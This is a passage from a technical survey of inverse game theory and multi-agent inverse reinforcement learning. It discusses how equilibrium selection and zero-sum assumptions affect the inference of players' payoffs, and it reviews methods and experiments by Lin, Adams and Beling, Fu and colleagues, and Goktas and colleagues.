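The amounts that strategic equivalence ignores can include the players' entire common interest. In the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player decides whether to give. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Whatever the other player does, refusing is better by 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to refuse, although each would get 2 more if both gave.

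Row's payoff falls by 1 if row gives and rises by 3 if column gives. The observer can replace the 3 with any other number without changing row's behaviour, and can do the same for column. Replacing both with 1 produces a zero-sum game in which each gift moves 1 from the giver to the recipient. Replacing both with −1 produces a game of common interest in which each gift lowers both players' payoffs by 1.

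| Payoffs (row, column) | Donation game | Zero-sum version | Common-interest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Only row gives | −1, 3 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Only column gives | 3, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Both refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An observer who assumes opposed interests can explain mutual refusal perfectly, and even predicts the correct payoff of 0 for each player. If the zero-sum version were the prior mean, Lin and colleagues' method would return it unchanged. An observer who assumes identical interests can explain the same refusal just as well. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls games that are equivalent to both a zero-sum game and an identical-interest game "zero-sum equivalent potential games".

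The error becomes harmful when someone uses the inferred payoffs to decide whether the players should sign an agreement to give. Under the true payoffs, each player would gain 2 from the agreement. Under the zero-sum version the agreement would achieve nothing, and under the common-interest version each would lose 2.

More data of the same kind can't correct the error, even if the players are noisy. At a logit noise level of 1, each player would give about 27% of the time in all three games, because refusing is better by 1 in each. Paying the players known amounts on top of their usual payoffs doesn't help either, because the same hidden difference remains. In a game with ten actions per player, that difference consists of 20 unknown numbers, because each player has one for each of the opponent's ten actions.

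### When data can expose a false zero-sum assumption

An observer who knows nothing about the payoffs of a one-move game cannot rule out that it is zero-sum from a single equilibrium. Even an observer who excludes constant payoffs can find a zero-sum explanation if each player has at least two actions. The observer gives each row action a number uᵢ and each column action a number vⱼ, chosen so that each player's numbers average zero under the observed strategy but are not all zero. If row's payoff is uᵢvⱼ, every action has an average payoff of 0 against the opponent's observed strategy, so the observed strategies are an equilibrium.

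For the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, this method can produce the following payoffs.

| Row's payoff | Column goes to the concert | Column goes to the film |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes to the concert | 2 | −1 |
| Row goes to the film | −4 | 2 |

When the pooled record has half the couples in each place, the method can produce ordinary matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which the row player wants to be with the column player and the column player wants to avoid the row player.

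Separate records of several equilibria are more informative. Suppose the observer knows that some couples always meet at the concert, others always meet at the film, and all have the same payoffs. If a zero-sum game explained both, interchangeability would imply that the outcomes where the players go to different places are also equilibria. All four outcomes would then have the same value, so the payoff matrix would be constant. An observer who knows that the couples care where they end up can therefore reject every zero-sum explanation.

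The observer can also watch how the players respond to each other. In a zero-sum game with two actions each, if going to the concert becomes more attractive to row when column goes more often, it must become less attractive to column when row goes more often. In the battle of the sexes, each player wants to follow the other. If the observer saw column follow row after a change in ticket prices altered row's habits, and saw row follow column after a change altered column's, the game could not be zero-sum or strategically zero-sum.

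This test doesn't work for the donation game, where neither player's best choice depends on what the other does. Repeated play can reveal the common interest, because a player's action can affect what the opponent does later. Suppose both players give until one refuses, and then both refuse forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving forever yields each player a total payoff of 20, while refusing now yields 3 and nothing later. The players can sustain giving whenever the discount factor is at least 1/3. In the zero-sum version, giving forever yields 0 and refusing now yields 1, so the players would not keep giving at any discount factor.

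An observer who sees only uninterrupted giving could still explain it with a zero-sum game in which giving is the better action. To rule this out, the observer must also see how the players respond to a refusal. If the game is zero-sum and the payoffs are the same in every round, the value of future play doesn't depend on past play, so the same strategies are optimal in every round. Giving and refusing would then both have to be optimal for both players, which again makes all four payoffs equal. But the players may never start giving, since refusing forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

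The simplest way to check whether the players' payoffs are strictly opposed is to look at direct evidence about those payoffs. Mutual refusal gives the players (0, 0) and mutual giving gives them (2, 2), and no downward-sloping line passes through both points. An attempt to negotiate a binding agreement might also be evidence that the game is not zero-sum, since no such agreement could benefit both players in a zero-sum game.

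### Adding a third player

With three players, payoffs that sum to zero guarantee very little. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if a third player, who has no choices to make, receives minus the total of the other two players' payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, this bystander would lose 3 whenever the couple spent the evening together. The couple would face the same choices, with the same three equilibria and the same problems for an observer. The construction also implies that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in three-player zero-sum games, because it is hard in two-player general-sum games.

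### Teams against an adversary

A team with a shared goal behaves like one player only if its members can coordinate. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) give an example in which two teammates and an adversary each show one side of a coin. Each teammate gets 1 if all three coins match and 0 otherwise, and the adversary loses whatever the team wins.

If all three players toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium, and the team wins a quarter of the time, when all the coins match. It is also an equilibrium for both teammates to always show tails while the adversary always shows heads. The team then gets 0, and neither teammate can improve on this alone, because the other's coin would still show tails. The equilibria therefore differ in value. Exchanging heads and tails in the second equilibrium gives a third. Suppose one teammate plays tails from the second equilibrium,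 the other plays heads from the third, and the adversary plays heads from the second. The first teammate could then win by switching to heads, so this combination is not an equilibrium, and the equilibria are not interchangeable.

Pooling causes a different error here than in the battle of the sexes. Suppose half the matches come from each of the two equilibria in which the team always loses. Each of the three players' pooled frequencies are then 50:50, and this profile is an equilibrium under the true payoffs. The observer would therefore accept the true payoffs but expect each teammate to receive an average payoff of 1/4, even though the team has never won.

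*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) uses the same game to show that the minimax theorem fails too. If the teammates choose their probabilities of heads, x and y, before the adversary chooses, the adversary can limit their chance of winning to the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y), so the most they can guarantee is 1/4. If the adversary has to choose first, its best choice is a fair coin, and the teammates can then win half the time by both showing heads. The theorem fails because the team's strategies can't be averaged. An equal mixture of "both show heads" and "both show tails" requires the teammates to match every time, which they can't do by tossing separate coins.

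Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams that can agree on a plan beforehand but must randomise independently. A team-maxmin strategy gives such a team its best guaranteed payoff. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, restates their result that every team-maxmin strategy is part of an equilibrium, and that these equilibria are exactly the ones that give the team its highest equilibrium payoff. The second part follows from the definition because, in any equilibrium, the adversary holds the team to the lowest payoff its strategy allows, which can't exceed the team's best guarantee.

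Basilico and colleagues argue that this concept avoids the equilibrium selection problem. It gives the observer a single value to forecast, but only by assuming that the team plays its best equilibrium. An observer who assumed this and saw the two teammates stuck on tails would reject the true payoffs.

Teammates who can share a private signal, or communicate freely during play, can act as one player whose actions are combinations of their individual actions. The two-player guarantees then hold again, but the observer has to record the teammates' joint actions, because their separate frequencies no longer describe the team's strategy. In the coin game, a signal doubles the team's guaranteed payoff from 1/4 to 1/2. With n players in total and m actions each, Basilico and colleagues prove that the largest possible improvement is a factor of mⁿ⁻². The improvement was usually much smaller in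 their random games, and with three players it levelled off at about 15% as the number of actions grew.

### Zero-sum networks

Some games with many players keep more of the two-player structure. In a polymatrix game, the players form a network. Each player chooses one action, plays it in a separate two-player game with every neighbour, and receives the sum of the payoffs. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues study the case in which all the players' payoffs always add up to zero.

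Nash equilibria of these games are easy to compute. For each player i, let wᵢ be at least the payoff that player i would get from any action against the others' strategies. The players' actual payoffs add up to zero, so the total of the wᵢ can't be negative, and it can be zero only if no player could gain by deviating. Minimising this total is a linear program whose solutions are exactly the equilibria. By contrast, Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals report in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that finding an exact equilibrium between a team and an adversary is complete for CLS, a class of problems with no known fast general algorithm.

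However, the value is no longer unique. Cai and colleagues give an example with three players in a line. Player a can only show heads, and wins 1 from b if their coins match but loses 1 to b otherwise. Player b has the same arrangement with c. If c shows heads, b breaks even with either side of the coin, because b wins 1 from one neighbour and loses 1 to the other. If b always shows tails, c's best response is heads, and the payoffs to a, b and c are −1, 0 and 1. If b tosses a fair coin instead, c can still show heads, and everyone averages 0. So b's choice between equally good strategies determines how much a loses and c wins. The minimax property also fails, because c's minimax strategy is to toss a fair coin, but c doesn't do this in any equilibrium.

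Cai and colleagues show that interchangeability can fail using a game in which three players each show heads or tails. Player a wants to match b, b wants to match c, and c wants to match a, while the other player in each pair wants the coins to differ. It is an equilibrium for all three to show heads, and another for all three to show tails. But if a plays its strategy from the tails equilibrium while b and c play theirs from the heads equilibrium, c loses to both and could beat both by switching to tails.

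An observer therefore can't take a's strategy from one match and the other players' strategies from another. Pooling whole matches is still safe, because the equilibria are the solutions of a linear program and so form a convex set. If all the players in the triangle choose heads in half the matches and tails in the other half, the pooled frequencies match every player tossing a fair coin, which is also an equilibrium. The observer must give each match the same weight for every player, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the weights can differ. Cai and colleagues also prove that if the players follow a shared signal from which nobody gains by deviating, their separate frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. Their proof implies that this equilibrium gives each player the same average payoff as the signal did, so pooling doesn't produce the false forecast that it did for the team.

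Even an observer who knew every player's total payoff for every combination of actions might not know who was competing with whom. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, evaders choose exits and inspectors choose which exits to watch. An inspector wins 1 for each evader caught, and an evader who isn't caught wins 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the whole game zero-sum, even though the games between individual pairs are not. Cai and colleagues prove that the payoffs of any zero-sum network can be rewritten so that each pair's payoffs have a constant sum and every player's total stays the same. The players would behave identically in both versions, so the observer could not tell from their play whether the conflict was between individual pairs or only across the whole network.

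## Methods for games that mix conflict and cooperation

An observer of a general-sum game can recover some of the zero-sum guarantees by assuming that the players have reached a special kind of equilibrium. Another approach is to test only the strategies the players used, without considering the game's other equilibria.

### Adversarial and coordination equilibria

An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player is worse off if the other deviates. A coordination equilibrium gives each player the highest payoff that player could get from any combination of actions. Both ideas come from research on learning to play general-sum stochastic games, where multiple equilibria are also a problem. Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a learning algorithm for games with a unique Nash equilibrium and recommended combining it with other techniques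 when a game has several.

Lin, Adams and Beling take the two equilibrium definitions from Hu and Wellman and from Littman's *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001). They describe both kinds of equilibrium as unique whenever they exist, and credit Littman with the proof for adversarial equilibria. However, only the equilibrium payoffs must be unique, and the strategies that produce them need not be.

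Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both adversarial equilibria, and let u be row's payoff. Row doesn't lose if column switches from y to y′, so u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′). Row can't gain by switching from x′ to x against y′, so u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′). Together, these give u(x, y) ≤ u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal, and the same argument works for column. It also follows that (x, y′) is an adversarial equilibrium and that a player can average strategies from different adversarial equilibria. Two-player adversarial equilibria therefore have the same equal payoffs, interchangeability and safe pooling as equilibria in zero-sum games.

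Lin, Adams and Beling prove that the adversarial equilibria of a zero-sum game are exactly its minimax equilibria, so the safe-option game still has infinitely many adversarial equilibria, one for every t.

A game's coordination equilibria also all give a player the same payoff, because each one gives every player their highest possible payoff. But strategies from different coordination equilibria can't be freely combined. In the driving game, both drivers keeping left and both keeping right are coordination equilibria, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash.

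The word "adversarial" is a little misleading, because the players' interests need not conflict. A driver who tosses a fair coin expects a payoff of −4.5 whatever the other driver does, so the coin-tossing equilibrium of the driving game is adversarial. An observer who sees two players toss coins and assumes an adversarial equilibrium can't tell whether they are playing matching pennies or the driving game, in which both want to avoid a crash.

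Many games have neither a coordination equilibrium nor an adversarial equilibrium. The battle of the sexes has no coordination equilibrium because the partners have different favourite evenings. It has no adversarial equilibrium because, in all three of its Nash equilibria, each partner would lose from some change in the other's plans.

Adversarial equilibria in which the players mix are also fragile. Suppose row's payoff for matching on heads in matching pennies rises from 1 to 2, while column still loses 1. In the only equilibrium, row shows heads 50% of the time and column shows heads 40% of the time, which gives row an average of 0.2. If column always showed tails instead, row would average 0, so this equilibrium is not adversarial, even though column still loses whenever row wins.

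Learning experiments also suggest that these equilibria can be rare. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that their algorithm converges if the one-move games that arise during learning meet restrictions based on these two kinds of equilibrium. They tested it on two small grid games, and in both, the one-move games that arose violated the restrictions.

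Lin, Adams and Beling expect their methods to extend easily to more players because the equilibria remain unique, but with three players only the payoffs in adversarial equilibria are sure to be unique. Strategies from different equilibria may no longer be interchangeable. Suppose players 1 and 3 each choose left or right and always get 0. Player 2 can decline to bet and get 0, or bet that the other two choose different sides, winning 1 if they do and losing 1 if they don't. It is an adversarial equilibrium for player 2 to decline while the others both choose left, or while they both choose right. But if player 1 chooses left as in the first equilibrium and player 3 chooses right as in the second, player 2 does better by betting, so the combination is not an equilibrium.

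### Five solution concepts

Lin, Adams and Beling build inference methods for adversarial and coordination equilibria and for three "utilitarian" concepts that select the behaviour with the highest total payoff. The counterexamples in the last column are original.

| Solution concept | Requirement | What is unique in a one-move game | A game with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial equilibrium | Neither player gains by deviating or loses if the other deviates | Each player's payoff | Safe-option game: any t |
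| Coordination equilibrium | No pair of actions gives either player more | Each player's payoff | Driving game: both left or both right |
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | No pair of actions has a higher total payoff | The total | Driving game: both left or both right |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Highest total of any Nash equilibrium | The total | Battle of the sexes: both at the concert or both at the film |
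| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Highest total of any correlated equilibrium | The total | Battle of the sexes: any lottery between the concert and the film |

According to the paper, it is easy to show that the three utilitarian solutions always exist and are unique. In the battle of the sexes, however, meeting at the concert and meeting at the film both have a total payoff of 3, so a rule that selects the highest total can't choose between them. The row player gets 2 from one and 1 from the other.

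In a stochastic game, even the total payoff of a utilitarian equilibrium may not be unique. Lin, Adams and Beling define the equilibrium state by state, using the payoffs the players expect later. Suppose the row player first chooses between ending the game, which gives row 1.5 and column 0, and continuing to the battle of the sexes. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 1.8 to row if the couple will meet at the concert, but only 0.9 if they will meet at the film. Row therefore continues in the first case, for a total of 2.7 from the start, and ends the game in the second, for a total of 1.5. Both ways of playing satisfy the definition.

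These counterexamples weaken the claims more than the methods, because each method only tests whether the observed policies meet certain conditions. In the notation of the zero-sum quadratic program, B averages rewards over the observed play and D turns rewards into total payoffs. Bᵢ does the same averaging as B when row always takes action i, Bʲ when column always takes action j, and Bᵢⱼ when both happen. If r₁ and r₂ are the two players' rewards, the conditions for every i and j are as follows.

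| Observed behaviour | Linear conditions |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | (Bᵢ − B)Dr₁ ≤ 0 and (Bʲ − B)Dr₂ ≤ 0 |
| Adversarial equilibrium | The Nash conditions, plus (Bʲ − B)Dr₁ ≥ 0 and (Bᵢ − B)Dr₂ ≥ 0 |
| Coordination equilibrium | (B − Bᵢⱼ)Dr₁ ≥ 0 and (B − Bᵢⱼ)Dr₂ ≥ 0 |
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | (B − Bᵢⱼ)D(r₁ + r₂) ≥ 0 |

The paper also lists the Nash conditions for a coordination equilibrium, but they are redundant because a player who already gets the highest possible payoff can't gain by deviating. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are also linear. They compare the payoff from each action a player takes with the payoff from every alternative, averaged over what the opponent does when the player takes that action.

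For adversarial equilibria, coordination equilibria and cooperative strategies, Lin, Adams and Beling give each player's rewards a Gaussian prior and look for the most probable rewards that satisfy the conditions. As in the zero-sum method, the likelihood assumes a unique solution, but the program does not enforce uniqueness.

The adversarial program imposes the zero-sum conditions on both r₁ and −r₂, and nothing links the two players' rewards. The observer therefore solves the zero-sum program twice, once for each player. If both players in matching pennies use both actions, this leaves four dimensions of the rewards undetermined, compared with two in the zero-sum case and six if the observer assumes only a Nash equilibrium.

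### Favouring rewards with a high total

The utilitarian Nash and correlated equilibria need a different method. Linear conditions can establish that the observed play is an equilibrium, but showing that it is the best one requires comparing it with every other equilibrium, and these change with the rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling know of no linear conditions that do this, so they use the equilibrium conditions as constraints and choose among the rewards that satisfy them with a linear program.

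Let V(s) be the players' total payoff from state s under the observed policies. Let y(s) be the highest total they could get by choosing any pair of actions once and then returning to those policies. The program maximises the sum over states of

V(s) − λ(y(s) − V(s)),

plus terms for whatever else the observer believes about the rewards. The second part favours rewards under which the players have little to gain by cooperating better. If it were the only part, the zero reward would be a perfect solution, so the program also favours a high V. A typical additional term penalises nonzero rewards. Since all of these terms double when every reward doubles, the observer must also limit the size of the rewards to keep the answer finite.

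If y(s) equals V(s) in every state, no behaviour, and so no other equilibrium, has a higher total than the observed play. But the best equilibrium of a game may still be far from the best outcome. In the donation game, mutual refusal is the only Nash equilibrium, so it is also the utilitarian one. Suppose the observer knows that giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and that mutual refusal yields 0, but doesn't know the gift's value to the recipient, g. Then V is 0 and y is the larger of 0 and 2(g − 1). The program assigns no penalty to any g up to 1, but penalises the true value of 3. It therefore tends to favour rewards that remove the donation game's conflict between individual and common interest.

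Lin, Adams and Beling support the program with a theorem about a related gap, which they say is smallest for the correlated equilibrium with the highest total. But the theorem compares equilibria under the same rewards, whereas the program holds the equilibrium fixed and compares rewards.

### Results in grid games and soccer

The paper tests all the concepts except adversarial equilibrium on two grid games, where two players try to reach their goals. They move simultaneously, one square per turn, and bounce back if they try to enter the same square. Each player gets a reward of 1 for reaching their goal, and the game ends as soon as either does. The players have separate goals in the first game and a shared goal in the second, where barriers block some moves half the time. In the coordination tests, neither player gets a reward unless they arrive together, which aligns their interests.

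The observer knows the complete policies, the transition probabilities and the solution concept. The table gives the errors in the inferred rewards, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. The two older methods are the single-agent program and Reddy's margin-based method.

| Solution concept | Grid game | New method | Single-agent method | Reddy's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | First | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
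| Cooperative strategy | Second | 0.0002 | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | First | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Coordination equilibrium | Second | 0.026 | 0.319 | 0.083 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | First | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Second | below 0.0001 | 0.311 | 0.083 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | First | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Second | 0 | 0.283 | 0.103 |

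An error of zero is surprising when so many rewards can explain the same equilibrium. Lin, Adams and Beling offer three explanations: moves always go in the intended direction, the policies come from learning algorithms built on the same solution concepts, and the observer has strong prior information and well-tuned penalties. So the results show that the programs can find the right rewards with enough help, but they don't show how much the observed play contributes.

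The results depend heavily on seeing the whole policy. In the first grid game, which has 72 states, the researchers replaced the players' strategies in some states with uniformly random ones. The utilitarian Nash method's error rose from 0 to 0.052 with one state missing and to 0.116 with ten, which is worse than Reddy's method with complete information.

A small error in the inferred rewards can also lower the players' payoff. In a test of the cooperative strategy in the first grid game, one player used the inferred rewards while the partner kept to the original policy. The error in the rewards was only 0.0015, but the average squared loss in the players' total payoff was 0.099, about half the loss with either older method.

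The grid games are also a poor setting for claiming that an equilibrium is unique. Hu and Wellman found three sets of equilibrium payoffs in their second grid game, and their learning algorithm sometimes failed to converge there. If the players' positions are symmetrical, any equilibrium that favours one player has a mirror image that favours the other and has the same total payoff.

For adversarial equilibria, Lin, Adams and Beling used a soccer game like the one in the zero-sum experiments. The players had opposed interests and used minimax policies, but the observer assumed only that they were playing an adversarial equilibrium. A player trained on the inferred rewards then played 5,000 rounds against each of four opponents. The table gives wins and losses for the strong covariance when the ball changes hands in 40% of collisions. The remaining rounds were ties.

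| Prior mean | Against true rewards | Against zero-sum method | Against Reddy's method | Against single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20.4%, 25.5% | 22.8%, 28.9% | 27.1%, 0% | 25.1%, 0% |
| Medium | 24.9%, 24.9% | 24.9%, 25.1% | 25.3%, 0% | 28.5%, 10.1% |
| Strong | 25.3%, 24.8% | 25.3%, 25.1% | 24.9%, 0% | 25.8%, 0% |

With the medium and strong means, dropping the zero-sum assumption barely reduced performance. With the weak covariance, the same player won 0% to 15% of rounds against an opponent using the true rewards and lost more than 30%, so the covariance again mattered more than the mean.

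The experiment is a weaker test of the adversarial method than it seems, because its priors still contain the zero-sum assumption that the method drops. Whenever a prior mean gives one player a positive reward, it gives the other an equal negative one. The adversarial program is the zero-sum program solved for each player, so the two methods should return the same rewards with these priors. The difference between their results with the weak prior mean probably comes from the setup or the solver. The experiment doesn't show how well the adversarial method works for players whose interests only partly conflict.

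### Inferring one player's reward at a time

All five methods require the observer to know which special solution the players have reached. The alternative is to use only the definition of a Nash equilibrium, which is that each player's policy is optimal when the others' policies are held fixed. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to one player at a time. The observer fixes all the other players at their observed policies, infers the remaining player's reward with a single-agent method, and repeats this for each player. An observer who has only a record of actions in a stochastic game must first estimate the policies, for instance by behavioural cloning.

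The observer never has to solve a multi-player game, and the number of equilibria doesn't matter. To rule out the zero reward, Fu and colleagues require the single-agent method to be "utility matching", which means that any policy optimal under the inferred reward must earn within ε of what the observed policy earns, under the true reward and every other reward in a given class. The observed policies then form an ε-equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

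In one-move games, the guarantee is stronger. If the observed play was an exact equilibrium and N players each optimise their inferred reward, no player can gain more than 2Nε under the true payoffs by deviating. The proof replaces the observed strategies with the new ones one player at a time, and each replacement changes any payoff by at most ε. The proof fails in most stochastic games, where a change in one player's policy also changes which states the others reach.

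Utility matching is hard to achieve when players use mixed strategies. Suppose both players in matching pennies toss fair coins. Any ordinary reward that makes the coin toss optimal for the row player also makes always showing heads optimal. The two strategies earn different amounts under a reward that simply pays for heads, so finding an optimal strategy does not guarantee utility matching. The single-agent method must therefore also reward randomness, as maximum-entropy methods do, which brings back an assumption about noise.

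Errors in the estimated policies also add up. If each estimated policy differs from the true one by at most c in every state, and rewards are at most r, the guarantee weakens by up to 2rNc/(1 − γ)². With two players (N = 2), rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of only 0.1% in each state could weaken the guarantee by 0.4.

Fu and colleagues tested the procedure on Keep-Away, a game in which one player tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to block the way. The most that either player could gain by deviating was about 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the original policies and 41 for random ones. Behavioural cloning and an existing method that searches for equilibria did slightly better, at about 0.03. Fu and colleagues regard the three as roughly equivalent, but the player trying to reach the landmark scored −6.5 with their method and between −3.8 and −4 with the others. They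 measured the gain from deviating by searching for a better policy, and because the search was imperfect, the true gain may have been larger. The adversary also gets an extra reward for its position, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum and may have equilibria with different payoffs.

An inferred reward that explains one equilibrium can badly misrepresent the game. Fu and colleagues show this with Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both go straight, each gets −10. The observer sees the row player swerve and the column player go straight. The procedure infers the following payoffs.

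| Inferred payoffs (row, column) | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0.26, −0.23 | 0.26, 0.27 |
| Row goes straight | −0.25, −0.23 | −0.25, 0.27 |

Under these payoffs, the observed outcome is the best one for each driver, so a game of conflict becomes one with a coordination equilibrium. Each driver's inferred reward also depends only on that driver's own action. A column driver trained on this reward would go straight even against an opponent who never swerves, and would lose 10.

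To avoid such failures, Fu and colleagues want the inferred reward to give the correct best payoff for a player against every possible opponent, not just the observed one. An observer could achieve this by watching the same player face different opponents. In their experiments, they instead restrict the reward to a formula whose unknowns can be identified from the observed play. In an auction, for example, a winning bidder's reward is the item's value to that bidder minus the price, and only that value is unknown.

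They simulated three types of auction with four bidders and recovered the bidders' average values fairly accurately in all three. They then tested one bidder in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, after lowering the rivals' average values by 1. The table gives the bidder's average payoff.

| How the bidder chooses bids | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
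| Copy of the observed bidding | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, unrestricted neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, one unknown value | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural-network reward did slightly better than copying against the original rivals and slightly worse against the new ones. Inferring a reward was clearly better than copying only when the observer already knew the reward's formula.

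### Inference as a zero-sum game

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, also test only the observed strategies, but infer all the players' payoffs together. Let x be the observed strategies and θ the unknown payoff parameters. For any alternative strategies y, they add up what each player would gain by deviating alone:

Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)],

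where uᵢ is player i's payoff and x₋ᵢ is what the other players do. The method looks for the θ that minimises the largest value this sum can take for any y. That value is zero exactly when x is an equilibrium under θ. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the amount the players would lose to best-responding opponents, the measure that would free Wang and Klabjan's method from its dependence on equilibrium selection.

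The search is itself a zero-sum game, even if the observed game is not. A "stabilizer" chooses payoffs that make the observed play look rational, and a "destabilizer" chooses the deviations that would be most profitable under those payoffs. In the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, for example, row goes to the concert two thirds of the time and column one third. Suppose the observer knows that a concert together and a film together are worth 3 to row in total, but not how that total is split. If the stabilizer tries 1.5 for each, row's average payoff is 2/3, and the destabilizer picks the deviation of always choosing the film, which would earn 1. The stabilizer must then raise the concert's value and lower the film's. At 2 and 1, both actions earn row 2/3, so row has no profitable deviation.

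In a finite one-move game whose payoffs are linear in θ, the stabilizer's problem is convex and the destabilizer's is concave. If the two alternate small improvements, they reach payoffs under which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, after on the order of 1/ε² steps. Finding payoffs that explain an equilibrium can therefore be much easier than finding an equilibrium for given payoffs, which is hard in general-sum games.

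Goktas and colleagues extend the result to many stochastic games, where the method still runs in polynomial time. The observer needs the players' full policies and a simulator that can compute how small changes in policies or parameters affect the rewards. The destabilizer's problem is no longer concave, but under their assumptions every local optimum is global, so gradual improvement can still solve it.

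They tested the one-move method on five economic games, with 500 simulated instances of each. Three are markets in which buyers with fixed budgets trade with sellers, and the buyers' preferences follow linear, Leontief or Cobb-Douglas formulas. The other two are standard models of competition between two firms, which choose quantities in Cournot competition and prices in Bertrand competition.

| Game | Unknown | True parameters recovered | Average gain from deviating |
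|---|---|---|---|
| Linear market | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Leontief market | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Cobb-Douglas market | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Linear market | Budgets and preferences | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Leontief market | Budgets and preferences | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Cobb-Douglas market | Budgets and preferences | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Cournot competition | Payoff parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
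| Bertrand competition | Payoff parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

When preferences are unknown in the linear market, the method finds parameters that explain the behaviour almost perfectly but are usually wrong. This is a failure of identification, which a better search can't fix. In the Leontief market the search itself does badly, probably because the payoffs have kinks. Goktas and colleagues describe the three markets as zero-sum, so only the Cournot and Bertrand games mix conflict with common interest. Both have a unique equilibrium, so these experiments don't test the method on a general-sum game where equilibrium selection matters.

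An observer who doesn't know the players' strategies can no longer avoid solving for an equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues also consider observers who see only samples of play, or summaries such as prices. Such an observer must find payoff parameters together with an equilibrium that reproduces the data, a combination they call a simulacrum. The data replace a rule for selecting among equilibria, but only if they all come from one equilibrium. The search is also as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general, and the method is guaranteed to reach only a point where small changes bring no further improvement.

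They applied this version to hourly electricity prices in Spain, modelling resellers who set prices and consumers who choose how much to buy. Its predictions had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. The test period, as described, runs from 2018 to 2020 and overlaps with the final year of the training data for both methods. The comparison covers only prices, and several sets of payoffs can imply the same prices, so it doesn't show whether the inferred payoffs are right.
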